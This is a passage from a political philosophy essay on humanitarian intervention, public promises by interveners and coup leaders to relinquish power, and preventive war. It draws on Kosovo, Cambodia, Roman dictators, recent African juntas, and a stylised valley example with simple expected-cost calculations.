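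Vietnam installed a government led largely by former members of the Khmer Rouge who had fled Pol Pot's purges. In February 1979, the two governments signed a treaty allowing Vietnamese troops to stay. The Khmer Rouge fought on from the Thai border with Chinese support, alongside other resistance groups. Vietnam's army stayed for ten years, and the government it protected forced large numbers of civilians to build defences along the border, where many died of malaria or stepped on mines.

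### Breaking the law to improve it

Neither intervention was legal on the usual reading of the Charter. In *From Nuremburg to Kosovo* (2001), Buchanan asks when it is justified to break a law in order to bring about a better one. At the Nuremberg trials, for example, the Allies punished German leaders for waging aggressive war. It was doubtful that this had been a crime when the leaders did it, but the trials helped to make it one.

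Critics say that reformers who break international law cannot sincerely respect the rule of law, or that they impose their personal morality without authority. Buchanan replies that someone who wants a lawful world may think the existing system falls far short of it, and that a reformer who appeals to human rights the system already recognises is not just imposing a private opinion. He therefore rejects what he calls legal absolutism, which *Equity to the Rescue* quotes as the view that it is "virtually never justifiable to violate international law".

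He still puts a serious burden of justification on the lawbreaker, and gives guidelines for judging how heavy it is. Other things being equal, an illegal act is harder to justify:

- the closer the legal system comes to the rule of law;
- the less seriously unjust the system is;
- the more legitimate the system is, which for Buchanan means the better the case for enforcing its rules;
- if the act violates one of the system's most fundamental and morally defensible principles.

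Other things being equal, it is easier to justify:

- the greater the improvement it would bring to the system;
- if it is likely to make the system more legitimate;
- if it is likely to make the system more just in the most basic respects;
- if it is likely to bring the system closer to its own most defensible principles.

The eight guidelines cover whether each fact makes breaking the law easier or harder to justify, but not by how much, so people can accept them all and still disagree about a case. For Kosovo, some guidelines support breaking the law and others count against it. International law is applied unevenly and has often failed to protect people from their own governments, which makes breaking it easier to justify. But the ban on aggressive war is one of its most important and defensible principles. Protecting human rights is another, and NATO could say it was choosing between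 them.

NATO's case is weakest on what new rule it was helping to create. Buchanan doubts that it would be an improvement to let regional alliances intervene whenever they judge that human rights require it. Under such a rule, China and Pakistan could form an alliance and invade Indian-controlled Kashmir. Several NATO governments insisted that Kosovo should not be a precedent. That was prudent, but a state cannot easily justify an illegal act as legal reform if it hopes nobody will follow its example. In 2014, Russia cited Kosovo to defend its annexation of Crimea. In 2005, UN members accepted a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, but they left decisions about force to the Security Council.

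Chandler, in *International Justice*, fears that the change would benefit only the powerful. He argues that interventionists attack the equality of states rather than sovereignty as such, because they limit the sovereignty of states like Yugoslavia while giving NATO's members a right to intervene at will. The same objection applies to Nozick's dominant agency, which alone can enforce its view of what is dangerous. Buchanan's guidelines meet this objection only if the new rule also gives weaker states some control over strong ones.

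They do not fit Vietnam well, because Vietnam was not trying to reform international law. The main argument for its invasion of Cambodia is the number of people who would otherwise have died, and that may be a good reason to break the law even without any plan to improve it. Buchanan (2009), in *Reforming the international law of humanitarian intervention*, allows for cases like this, since he describes Kosovo as only the latest of several illegal interventions with plausible moral justifications.

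### Can outsiders make a people free?

Outsiders who may stop a massacre need a further justification for deciding how the survivors should be governed. John Stuart Mill thought a people should generally win its freedom for itself. Michael Walzer argued that a state protects a common life its citizens have built over generations, and that outsiders may override its sovereignty only to stop crimes that shock the conscience of mankind. Critics reply that a murderous state is usually the greatest threat to its own citizens.

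The philosopher Arthur Applbaum goes further in *Forcing a People to Be Free* (2007), arguing that it can sometimes be permissible to force a people to govern itself. This sounds like a contradiction, because a people that obeys outsiders is not governing itself. Applbaum replies that millions of individuals can act together as one free agent only if they have institutions through which they can deliberate and decide. A tyrant destroys or prevents such institutions. His subjects may each have a will of their own, but they have no collective will that an outsider could override by removing him. Forcing a people to be free therefore means forcing individuals into a condition in which they can become a self-governing people.

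Applbaum's argument resembles Kant's argument for forcing one's neighbours into a state, but Applbaum applies it to people who already live under a government, whom Kant would usually forbid to rebel. It is also a good answer to the claim that outsiders insult a people's independence by overthrowing its tyrant, because a tyrant can stay in power without the people choosing to keep him, as Pol Pot did in Cambodia.

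The argument does less to justify what comes next. Individual Cambodians still had a claim not to be bombed, conscripted or ruled by foreigners without good reason, whether or not they formed a collective agent. Some people may also prefer a bad government of their own to a better one imposed from abroad. An intervener can reply that these people have no right to keep their neighbours under a tyrant, but this reply justifies only the force needed to free those neighbours. Outsiders are also poorly placed to judge when a people cannot speak for itself. An invader has an interest in overlooking a country's collective life, and may not see how much of it there is in village councils, illegal unions and an underground press.

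Applbaum's argument therefore supports an intervener only if the people end up governing themselves. Vietnam replaced Cambodia's murderous dictatorship with one that killed far fewer people, but Cambodians did not vote in a competitive national election until the UN held one in 1993. Kosovo did better, because the UN took over its administration when the war ended and voters elected an assembly in 2001, though international officials could overrule it.

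### Three conditions and two wars

The three conditions from the valley give these results.

| Condition | NATO in Kosovo | Vietnam in Cambodia |
|---|---|---|
| Order-building | Partly met. NATO handed civil administration to the UN, but little bound NATO itself. | Not met. Vietnam installed a one-party government that depended on its army. |
| Least coercive means | Doubtful. NATO had not offered the milder terms it later accepted. | Probably met by the invasion, but doubtful for the occupation. |
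| Relinquishment | Partly met. NATO accepted a UN mandate for its troops but set no date to leave. | Not met at first. In 1985, Vietnam promised to leave by 1990, and it left in 1989. |

NATO's score on the first condition reflects how two international courts responded to its bombing of Yugoslavia. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice, which decided it had no jurisdiction in any of the cases. The UN's war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia did have jurisdiction over crimes by NATO personnel, but its prosecutor reviewed the bombing and decided not to open an investigation. That decision may have been right, but it gave the Serbs little evidence that NATO was subject to the same law as they were.

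Taken together, the conditions favour NATO, but many people would find it easier to defend Vietnam's invasion than NATO's bombing. The order-building condition is the main reason the conditions depart from that judgement. It is implausible that Vietnam should have left the Khmer Rouge in power because it had no plan for a fair constitution. The passer-by is exempt from this condition, and an army that stops hundreds of thousands of murders must be exempt too. The condition makes more sense applied to the government Vietnam went on to impose, since stopping the killing did not entitle Vietnam to choose Cambodia's rulers for a decade.

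The overthrow and the occupation are not easy to judge separately, because the Khmer Rouge might well have returned if Vietnam had left in February 1979. Some of the occupation was therefore part of the rescue, just as guarding the quarry road was part of stopping the dam. Vietnam could have justified keeping an army on the border more easily than keeping one party in power, and it could have asked other states to send troops or supervise an election. Those states might have refused, since most of them were condemning Vietnam, but asking would have given Vietnam a better answer to the charge that it wanted Cambodia for itself.

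Kosovo raises the opposite problem, that an intervener can set up reasonably good institutions afterwards without having been justified in starting the war. If the bombing killed more innocent people than it saved, and its other benefits were too small to make up for those deaths, a UN administration could not put that right. The least-coercive-means condition would also rule out such a war, if doing nothing counts as an option.

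How long troops stay is a poor guide to whether an intervener has given up its power. Vietnam's army left Cambodia after ten years, while NATO-led troops were still in Kosovo after 25. Few people conclude that NATO held on to power more than Vietnam did, because the troops in Kosovo had a UN mandate and most of the population wanted them there. Vietnam had no such mandate, and its neighbours had little reason to trust what it said about its plans. It announced partial withdrawals from 1982, but foreign governments often dismissed them as troop rotations.

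## Does a public promise to give up power make a difference?

When household A puts guards on the quarry road, it will face the same distrust that Vietnam faced in Cambodia. Suppose A announces beforehand that it will hand control of the guards to a valley council after the next harvest. If the other households have good reason to believe this, A meets the relinquishment condition.

If A keeps its promise, the other households live under its power for one season rather than indefinitely. The promise may also be evidence of what A wants, because a household that only wants to prevent a flood loses little by agreeing to leave. If A stays past the harvest, the others can complain that it broke its promise, without having to argue about how long is too long.

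A public promise to give up power matters when force leaves the intervener with lasting power over other people. A passer-by who pins down an attacker need not make one, because there is no power left to give up once the police arrive.

### Why the promise must be public

Under Kant's publicity test, from an appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, a plan is wrong if announcing it would make it fail or provoke everyone's opposition. If A intends to rule the valley permanently, it has to hide this, because the other households have 18 adults to A's 12 and would probably unite before A's guards reached the road. Kant takes such predictable opposition as a sign that the plan threatens everyone unjustly.

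The test can show that a plan is wrong, but not that it is right. As Kant points out, someone with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal his plans. If A had 25 of the 30 adults, it could announce that it meant to rule forever and then do so. The test is therefore least useful for judging very powerful interveners, who are the ones people have most reason to fear.

Kant adds another principle, which is more relevant to promises to step down. If a plan needs publicity in order to succeed, he thinks it agrees with both right and politics, because it can work only by removing people's distrust. A's promise needs publicity, because a promise made only to A's own guards won't reassure B, and B cannot complain when A breaks it. Kant did not develop the principle, and one might object that a swindler needs publicity too. Kant could reply that the swindler's real plan is to break his promise,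 and that he has to keep this plan secret.

Secret exceptions also fail the test. Kant discusses a state that promises another state help or territory, but releases itself from the promise when its own survival is at stake. If it announced this policy, other states would avoid making agreements with it. Similarly, A may privately intend to leave only if it decides that the valley no longer needs it. If A said so openly, the others would see that it had promised very little.

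### The commitment problem

An actor strong enough to impose order is often strong enough to break its promise to give up power. A wants the others to believe its promise now, but they can foresee that A may benefit from breaking it once in power. This is a commitment problem, and it can arise even if A is honest. A may sincerely promise in spring to leave, then come to believe by autumn that leaving would be reckless because household C has begun to cut stone.

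Dictators also have reason to hold on to power because, as the political scientist Menaldo observes, many face prison, exile or death after losing it.

Suppose staying in power is worth 80 sacks of grain to A, including 50 from control of the quarry. If A steps down, there is a one in four chance that the others will punish it for what it did in power, at a cost of 120 sacks. Leaving therefore costs A an expected 80 + 0.25 × 120 = 110 sacks. If A cares only about grain, it will keep its promise only if breaking it would cost more than that. In general, it leaves only if

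c > g + f,

where c is the expected cost of breaking the promise, g is the gain from staying and f is the expected cost of punishment after leaving. A may also care about its honour or its neighbours' respect, and these would add to c.

In the formula, the more the others threaten to punish A for what it does in power, the larger f becomes and the less likely A is to leave. This makes it harder to use the promise to hold A to account. The others can reduce this difficulty by reserving the heaviest penalties for staying too long, which raises c.

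### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic tried to solve the problem by law. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, the Republic's chief elected magistrates, could name a dictator with very wide powers to carry out a particular task. By tradition, he had to resign within six months. Unlike A, he held office under the law, but he faced the same temptation to keep his power.

The six-month limit may not have been a standing rule. In his history of the office, discussed in *Dictator* (Bryn Mawr Classical Review, 2022), Mark Wilson accepts that the ancient historians mention such a limit for the first dictators. But some later ones stayed longer, and Wilson thinks that in practice a dictator was supposed to resign as soon as he had finished his task. Only one dictator in the 66 known cases tried to stay beyond his mandate.

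That record depended on more than promises. A dictator could not appoint himself, the consuls remained in office under him, and he needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury. Wilson also thinks dictators before the first century BC could not count on an army loyal to them personally, though the reviewer suggests this is debatable.

It also helped that many of the tasks had an obvious end. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual against plague. He started raising troops but had to resign before he could lead them to war, and he faced prosecution the following year.

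Sulla had a loyal army, and he marched on Rome with it twice. In 82 BC, an assembly passed a law making him dictator, with the task of writing laws and reconstituting the state. The law set no end date and gave him immunity for everything he had done or would do. He had already begun his proscriptions, publishing lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. As dictator, he changed the constitution to favour his own side, and then resigned.

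Julius Caesar was dictator for only 11 days in 49 BC, when he held elections. He later received a ten-year term and, in early 44 BC, the title *dictator perpetuo*, often translated as "dictator for life". A group of senators murdered him within two months. Wilson reads the phrase as "without interruption", so Caesar could have kept his powers for as long as he saw fit and might one day have resigned, but he had not committed himself to doing so.

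Sulla's case is awkward for the view that giving up power justifies having taken it. He gave up his power when nobody could have forced him to, but this did not justify the killings. While he ruled, Romans had no assurance that he would ever leave.

### Portugal and Egypt

Soldiers who seize power today are in a position closer to A's, because no law entitles them to it. They often promise elections. In *The Democratic Coup d'Etat* (2012), the legal scholar Ozan Varol argued that some coups promote democracy. He set out seven conditions for a democratic coup:

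- the coup is against an authoritarian or totalitarian regime;
- the military is responding to persistent popular opposition to that regime;
- the regime has refused to step down;
- people respect the military highly, usually because it relies on conscripts;
- the military acts in order to overthrow the regime;
- it holds free and fair elections within a short time;
- it transfers power to the elected leaders.

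Varol expects the soldiers to write their own preferences into the new constitution by controlling the drafting, inserting particular provisions or creating institutions that preserve their influence.

His main example is Portugal. In April 1974, a group of mostly middle-ranking officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted nearly five decades. They promised to hold elections for a constituent assembly within a year, and Portugal voted on the first anniversary of the coup. A parliamentary election followed a year later. The officers kept a constitutional role until civilians abolished it in 1982.

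Egypt began in a similar way. In February 2011, after huge protests, the army's senior generals took over from President Hosni Mubarak and said they would govern for six months or until elections. They stayed in power for 16 months. They gave themselves the power to make laws just before Mohamed Morsi, the winner of the presidential election, took office in June 2012. Morsi soon took that power from them, but the army removed him in July 2013. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the general who led that coup, became president in 2014 after officially winning about 97% of the vote.

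Varol (2013), in *Egypt's Non-Democratic Coup d'Etat*, argued that the second coup did not meet his conditions. Morsi had won a free election a year earlier, and Varol saw no sign that Morsi would refuse to leave office if he lost the next one. In his view, the army should have let the voters remove Morsi. This argument is a version of the least-coercive-means condition, and it seems right, though Morsi had worried many Egyptians with a decree that put his decisions beyond judicial review.

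Varol counted Egypt's 2011 coup among his examples of a democratic coup before anyone could know how it would turn out. The test's last two conditions concern what soldiers do later, so nobody can apply the full test on the day of a coup. Landau, another legal scholar, found the article's theory and case studies persuasive, but the Egyptian case has looked weaker since the army removed Morsi.

The outcomes may have differed partly because the Portuguese officers could not rule alone. They disagreed bitterly among themselves, and the 1975 election gave civilian parties a strong claim to govern. In Egypt, the generals had been part of the old regime, and they kept the army united under their command. Two cases cannot show that this difference was decisive, but it fits the Roman evidence about loyal armies.

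Even when soldiers hand over power, much of what they put in place may remain. Turkey's army seized power in 1980 and held elections in 1983, but the constitution it introduced in 1982 is still in force, with many amendments.

Kant would object to Portugal's coup as well as Egypt's. He argues that rebels fail the publicity test, because a people setting up a state could not openly reserve the right to use force against its head. But under a dictatorship, even people with a just plan may have to hide it, because the police will arrest anyone who announces it. They then need secrecy because the dictator is unjust, not because they are. Kant's test is more convincing when applied to what the officers intend to do after taking power.

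### What larger samples show

*Electoral Reversals*, a working paper by Hein Goemans and Nikolay Marinov, covers coups from 1960 to 2001. Most coup leaders before 1990 kept power, but 74% of the coups after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. One likely reason for the change is that Western governments began to make aid depend on elections once the Cold War ended.

Greece and Mali fit this pattern. Greek officers took power in 1967 and stayed until 1974, when a disastrous intervention in Cyprus brought them close to war with Turkey. Malian soldiers overthrew a dictator in 1991, and the country held competitive elections a year later.

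Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, examined military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014. Coup leaders have to justify both their right to rule and the way they took power. Grewal and Kureshi argue that those who overthrew an elected government are less likely than other coup leaders to hold elections, even though they might be expected to need them most. The exception is leaders with ties to US military aid. The overall pattern makes some sense, since a general who claims that the voters chose badly has a reason to avoid another vote. Grewal and Kureshi trace the difference through Nigeria's coup in 1983 and Egypt's in 2013.

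The kind of army may also matter. Powell reports in *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?* that, in a sample of more than 170 coups, conscript armies were significantly more likely than others to oversee a democratic transition. Powell's explanation is that an army drawn from the whole population is more likely to act in that population's interest.

These studies count elections and transitions, so they do not show how much difference a promise makes. Soldiers who promise elections might have held them without the promise. A coup leader may also win the election and keep power, as Sisi did. Some political scientists who classify coups disregard promised elections when one officer replaces another, because nobody knows yet whether the vote will take place.

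### Africa since 2020

The military governments that have taken power in Africa since 2020 have a much worse record than the 74% would suggest.

Mali's officers overthrew the president in August 2020. According to allAfrica's *Mali's Military Leader Is Consolidating Power. Why This Is Dangerous*, the officers' leader, Assimi Goïta, promised elections within 18 months and later within 24. Observers expected a short transition, and the regional bloc ECOWAS lifted its financial embargo within months. But Goïta's government banned political parties, and in 2025 it removed a rule that had barred him from standing for president. He also became defence minister in May 2026, after attackers killed the previous one. Global Rift's *The Sahel's Juntas Promised Security. They Delivered a Siege* (2026) reports that he was still Mali's ruler that October, when he met Vladimir Putin in Moscow.

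In Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré seized power in September 2022 and promised elections by June 2024. *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that his government put off any transition until 2029. In April 2026, Traoré told people to forget about democracy.

Niger's General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in July 2023 and announced a three-year plan to restore democracy. In 2025, he postponed the elections, according to Eurasia Review's *Coup Leaders' Promises Fall Short*, which puts the region's average time between a coup and elections at 2.4 years. Vidjingninou's *L'Alliance des États du Sahel* reports that Mali and Niger both recommended extending their transitions by five years.

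Other leaders held elections and won them. Mahamat Déby, who took over Chad in 2021, promised a vote within 18 months but held it after three years. Guinea's Mamadi Doumbouya, who seized power the same year, agreed to elections by the end of 2024. His transitional charter barred him from standing, but a new constitution removed that restriction, and he won in December 2025. Gabon's Brice Oligui Nguema promised in 2023 to return power to civilians. He held the presidential election in April 2025, a few months ahead of schedule. He left the army to stand in it and won more than 90% of the vote.

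Sudan's Abdel Fattah al-Burhan promised elections for July 2023, but three months earlier war broke out between his army and the paramilitary force that had joined it in the 2021 coup.

None of the coup leaders in these seven countries handed power to somebody else by the date he first set. All seven had promised elections or civilian rule, so nobody could tell from the promises which of them meant to leave.

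Two newer cases have later deadlines. Madagascar's officers took power in October 2025 and promised elections within two years. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers intervened in November 2025, a day before officials were due to announce election results. Anews' *Guinea-Bissau sets presidential, legislative elections for Dec. 6* (2026) reports that the soldiers set the December 6 date under pressure from ECOWAS, which had rejected an earlier timetable. They were still detaining a leading opposition politician, so holding the vote on time would not by itself make it fair.

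The governments in the Sahel, the dry region that includes Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, tied their rule to defeating jihadist insurgents. That task has no obvious end, and the rulers decide for themselves whether they have finished it. By contrast, a Roman dictator appointed to hammer in a nail had a task with a clear end. If A promises to stay until the valley is safe, its promise has the same problem as those in the Sahel, because A can always point to another dam as a reason to stay.

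Breaking a promise can also have consequences for the rulers, but not necessarily good ones. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani in Niger's capital for several hours. allAfrica's *Le coup d'État manqué au pays rappelle aux dirigeants militaires leurs promesses* (2026) treats the fighting as a reminder to the military rulers of their promises. Another coup is a poor way to hold a coup leader to account, since the next officer may break his word too. Traoré himself overthrew an officer who had taken power earlier the same year.

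### East Timor

The United Nations did hand over power in East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. In August 1999, 78.5% of voters chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than 1,000 people and drove most of the population from their homes. Indonesia agreed to let in an Australian-led force, and in October the Security Council set up a UN administration with full power to make laws, govern and run the courts.

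This was close to absolute power, and Timorese leaders complained that they had little share in it. But the UN transferred it in steps. A cabinet formed in July 2000 had equal numbers of Timorese and foreign members. Voters elected a constituent assembly in August 2001, and an all-Timorese cabinet took office the next month. East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. The Council had first authorised the administration until January 2001, so a missed date does not always mean that a ruler intends to stay.

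Unlike most interveners, the UN gained little by staying. Its member states were paying for the mission and its officials had careers elsewhere, so g in the formula above was small or even negative. The UN also had the Council's authority and the support of most Timorese. The case therefore shows how to hand over power in stages, but not how to get an unwilling ruler to leave.

The handover may also have come too soon. In 2006, a dispute within the new army led to fighting that killed dozens of people and drove about 150,000 from their homes. The government asked foreign troops to return, but by then elected Timorese leaders were making that decision.

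### Making a promise harder to break

An intervener can do several things to make its promise more credible, but each has its own weakness.

| Device | How it helps | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed end date | Everyone can see when the intervener has broken its word. | The intervener moves the date, as Niger's rulers did, or leaves before the new order can survive. |
| Divided control | No single person or group can keep power alone. | One partner removes the others, or they fight, as in Sudan. |
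| Outside guarantor | Someone else can punish the intervener for staying. | The guarantor loses interest, or the intervener stops depending on it. |
| Advance transfer of assets | The intervener loses the means to rule, or the profit from ruling. | It may no longer be able to finish the job. |
| Ban on standing for office | The coup leader cannot use an election to keep power. | He repeals the ban, as in Mali and Guinea. |

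An end date makes the other devices easier to use, although it does nothing by itself to make the intervener leave. A guarantor needs to know when to act, and council members are more likely to object together if they agree on when the intervener should have left.

Dividing control between people who need one another is more useful than dividing it between two armies. The council could pay the guards while A commands them, much as the Roman Senate controlled a dictator's money. In Mali, by contrast, Goïta divided control among everyone except himself. According to allAfrica, he created several special units that report to the executive, which makes it harder for any one group to move against him.

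Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger completed their withdrawal from ECOWAS in January 2025, which weakened the outside body best placed to press them for elections. A guarantor's threat works better if the intervener cannot escape it by leaving an organisation.

In the valley example, one device may not be enough. Suppose a neighbouring valley says it will stop trading with A if A stays too long. A would lose 100 sacks if this happened, but there is only a 50% chance that it will, so c = 50. That is far below the 110 sacks A would lose by leaving. If A gives the quarry to the council first, it loses 30 + 30 = 60 sacks by leaving, which is still more than 50. If the others also promise not to punish A for reasonable acts during the emergency, and A believes them, the loss falls to 30, and even a selfish A will leave.

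An amnesty of this kind has a moral drawback, because some people may lose the chance of redress. It should not cover murder or torture. It also should not cover future acts, as Sulla's did, because that would encourage A to abuse its power.

Transferring assets early has a different drawback. If A gives up its guards before B stops building, A cannot prevent the flood. So A should first give up whatever it does not need to prevent the flood, such as the quarry's profits or the right to settle disputes about sheep, and can hand over the guards last.

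Ideally, the handover would need no further decision by A. The Welchia worm, for example, had a built-in expiry date, and proposals for AI guardians designed to step down use a similar idea. But an automatic handover reassures people only if they can check that it will work, and Welchia's victims could not check this before it entered their computers.

### What does the moral work?

Suppose A could take control of the quarry road in any of these ways:

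- it says nothing about its plans, but leaves after the harvest;
- it promises to leave and means it, but nothing would stop it from staying;
- it promises to leave, and gives the others the means to make it do so.

The first A does leave, but nobody could have known this when the blockade began. If we judge A's decision by the evidence it had then, as Lazar does for defensive force, leaving later cannot make the decision right. A might know its own intentions, but it should doubt whether they will last through a year in power, and the others have even less reason to rely on them.

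The credibility of the promise also affects whether the coercion is proportionate. Suppose A will rule for one year if it keeps its promise and for ten if it breaks it. If there is a 90% chance that A will keep it, the expected length of A's rule is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. If the chance is 50%, it is 5.5 years. A has to count these extra years of domination among the harms of stopping the dam.

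A Kantian has another reason to prefer the third A. Under the second A, the other households are unfree, like the slave with a kind master, because everything depends on A's choice, even if A would never break its word. An enforceable promise changes this once the others have the means to enforce it. A still has power over them, but it no longer decides alone how long that power lasts.

This suggests that whether an intervener may take lasting power depends mostly on the credibility of its promise to give up that power. The promise itself matters too, especially if others rely on it. If B lays down its weapons because A has promised to leave, A owes it to B to leave, whether or not B could still force it out. ECOWAS gave up some of its pressure on Mali's officers when it lifted the embargo, so the officers had a stronger duty to keep to their timetable.

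A then owes the handover, but completing it doesn't excuse what A did before. If A credibly commits to it and later breaks its word, its original decision may still have been justified, but each further month of its rule is a new wrong.

Requiring a public promise to give up power should not rule out urgent rescues like Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge, since a rescuer may have no time to make a credible promise and no one to make it to.

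## Who decides that the danger is real, and what if every rival claims the same permission?

When Vietnam invaded Cambodia, nobody needed a forecast to see the danger from the Khmer Rouge, but household A needs one to judge the danger from B's dam. So far, the example has assumed that everyone in the valley knows the dam has a 10% chance of bursting. A real household would have only its own estimate, which might be wrong, and B would have its own estimate of how dangerous A is.

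### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emptive force forestalls an attack that is about to begin, while preventive force targets a threat that may arise later. If B's sons are running towards A's house with lit torches, A pre-empts them by tackling them at the gate. If B has merely bought more rifles than a household needs, and A raids B because it expects trouble in a few years, A is using preventive force. The US government blurred this distinction in its 2002 National Security Strategy, which promised "preemptive" action even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Shue (2005) points out in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* that this was a defence of preventive war, relabelled as pre-emption.

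It is not obvious why a few years' difference in timing should matter morally. In *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, the philosopher Steven Lee treats timing as a stand-in for whether an attack is what the lawyer Yoram Dinstein calls incipient, meaning that an opponent has already set it in motion in an apparently irrevocable way. Criminal law similarly punishes attempts and conspiracies only once someone has taken a step towards carrying out the plan. B's sons have taken such a step, but buying rifles is compatible with many plans, including defence against A.

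Someone who pre-empts an attack has to interpret what an opponent is doing now, while someone who uses preventive force has to predict what the opponent will be able to do and whether it will want to do it. They also have to judge whether anything will change the opponent's mind in the meantime, and the opponent may not know the answers to these questions either.

Even a good judge will make many mistakes if few rivals would ever attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 rivals look threatening and five of them would attack if left alone. The judge recognises 90% of the attackers and wrongly accuses 20% of the others. If he attacks everyone he accuses, he attacks 4.5 real aggressors and 19 harmless rivals on average, so about four in five of his wars are against someone who would have left him in peace. To be right more often than wrong, he would have to accuse fewer than 5% of the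 harmless ones. The same judge can be more reliable about people with torches, because most of them are attackers.

Lee also doubts that a preventive war can ever be a last resort, because a state that fears a distant attack can still negotiate, find allies or strengthen its deterrent. He adds that the danger usually lies in the intentions of the target's rulers, so removing it means overthrowing them, which takes a much bigger war than stopping one attack. Dipert, by contrast, argues that a few preventive wars could be justified, depending on what the attacker can know. Lee's argument about last resort is weakest when B will soon be too strong for anyone to stop, because trying every alternative first may use up the time in which force would have worked.

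### Luban's case against a general permission

In *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban (2004) asks what rule states should follow on preventive war, rather than whether a particular one would do more good than harm. He considers a general permission for states to attack an emerging threat whenever striking early is better than waiting until the enemy is about to attack. He tests this rule by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time.

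Luban thinks a rule permitting preventive war would have terrible results even if every state were honest. It would permit far too many wars. Henry Kissinger warned in 2002 that it would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other, and Luban adds that either superpower could have used it to justify a first strike during the Cold War. It would also make war depend on questions that people judge badly. Reasonable people disagree about remote risks, leaders under pressure seldom weigh them rationally, and once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the threat would have materialized. Finally, the rule would make rivals legitimate targets for each other.

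Dishonest states could also exaggerate threats, as Luban thinks US leaders did before invading Iraq in 2003. He gives this less weight because the moral question is what an honest state may do.

These arguments reflect a worry that Luban finds in Walzer. States buy weapons, form alliances and move troops all the time. If such decisions can justify war, starting a war becomes an ordinary part of politics.

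One might reply that a permissive rule could reduce the total amount of violence if early wars prevent larger ones, so it is unclear how many wars are too many. Luban answers that nobody can test this, and that states which treated war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. That record is strong evidence against routine aggression, but weaker evidence against a carefully limited permission, whose limits those states would have ignored anyway.

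Luban himself accepts a limited permission for a state to attack a rogue state that threatens it. He defines a rogue state as one with a militaristic government, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on that ideology and a growing capacity to do harm. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. He thinks an attack by such a state can be imminent in the sense of being very probable, even if it is not coming soon, and gives 80% as a possible threshold.

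This creates a difficulty because small risks add up over time. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one attack in N years is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which reaches 80% after a little over 15 years. Luban refuses to call such an attack imminent, because an opponent with a 10% chance of attacking in a given year probably has no plan to attack. The total grows only because accidents happen and people change their minds. He therefore requires evidence about the particular opponent's history, policy and intentions, as well as a probability.

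The limited permission doesn't cover B's dam, because B doesn't intend to flood anyone. Luban excludes unintended threats so that few wars are permitted, and he excludes threats to prosperity because including them would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. A would have to rely on the right to defend the people below the dam.

Luban also allows only the likely victim to attack. A nuclear-armed Iraq might have given Iran or Israel a case for war, but not the United States. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the common view that anyone may defend a victim, and it leaves weak victims without help. Another problem is that each side may call the other a rogue. A has armed guards, a blockade and a stated willingness to fight, so on a hostile reading it meets more of Luban's criteria than B does.

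### When both sides have the permission

If A may attack B because B might become dangerous, B may attack A for the same reason. Luban borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people may each have to shoot the other in self-defence, to stop the other from shooting in self-defence.

Shue explains how this happens by comparing two worlds. In one, nearly everyone accepts a rule against striking first. State B expects state A to hold back, so B has little reason to strike, and A has little reason to fear B. Some states will still attack out of greed or hatred, but the rule mostly removes one common motive for war, the fear of being hit first. In the other world, everyone is permitted to attack preventively. B then has good reason to fear A and so a reason to strike, which gives A a reason to fear B.

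A small calculation shows how much fear it takes. Say a household loses 100 sacks of grain if it suffers a surprise raid, and 40 if it prevents one by raiding first. Raiding first pays if the chance of a raid is above 40%. There is a 10% chance that B is hostile and will raid A whatever A does. If B is peaceful, there is some chance f that it will raid A out of fear. The chance that B will raid A is then

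0.1 + 0.9f,

which is above 40% if f is more than a third. B can make the same calculation about A. So two peaceful households may fight if each thinks there is a better than one in three chance that the other, though peaceful, is frightened enough to strike. If A announces that it may raid anyone who might become dangerous, f goes up on both sides.

As Shue recognises, this argument assumes that the opponent responds to what one does. Some terrorists will try to kill their enemies regardless, and threatening them makes them no more dangerous. But an intervener can rely on this exception only if it can identify such people accurately and everyone else can see that only they are targets, since a vague threat gives peaceful bystanders a reason to arm. Shue thought the Bush administration's policy was too broad to meet these conditions.

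If A claims that its own fear is reasonable and B's is not, it must base its permission on something that is true of B but not of A. "Might become dangerous" is true of both, and A, with 12 adults and a force of guards, is the more dangerous. If possible danger were enough to justify an attack, the weakest household would have the best case for attacking the strongest. Pre-emption usually avoids this problem because only one side is running with torches, although two armies can mobilise at the same time.

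A can also let household C inspect its weapons and ask B to accept the same inspection. If B refuses, A can point to a relevant difference in their conduct. The refusal doesn't prove that B plans an attack, but it is better evidence of such a plan than B's strength is.

### Answering for a forecast

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a way to hold states accountable for such judgements. They reject a complete ban on preventive force because waiting can be dangerous. Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by then it was harder to stop. Buchanan and Keohane also refuse to let each state decide alone.

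Under their scheme, a state that wants to use preventive force first makes a contract with a diverse group of other states. It must then present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to a review by an impartial body. After the attack, the reviewers check whether the state's claims were accurate and whether its use of force was proportionate.

An intervener whose action proves unjustified would owe compensation. If it occupied the target country, it would lose much of its power to make decisions there, but would still have to feed and protect the inhabitants. States that opposed the attack would also face review. A government that voted against action, claiming there was no weapons programme, may have to pay a penalty if there was one.

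If the Council blocks the proposal, the state can take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would have its own checks before and after the attack.

Buchanan and Keohane anticipate that powerful states may evade penalties. An intervener could refuse to pay, so they suggest that it deposit assets beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the US-Iran hostage crisis. A permanent member could also veto the reviewers' findings. To prevent this, the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that any nine of the 15 members could pass them without a veto.

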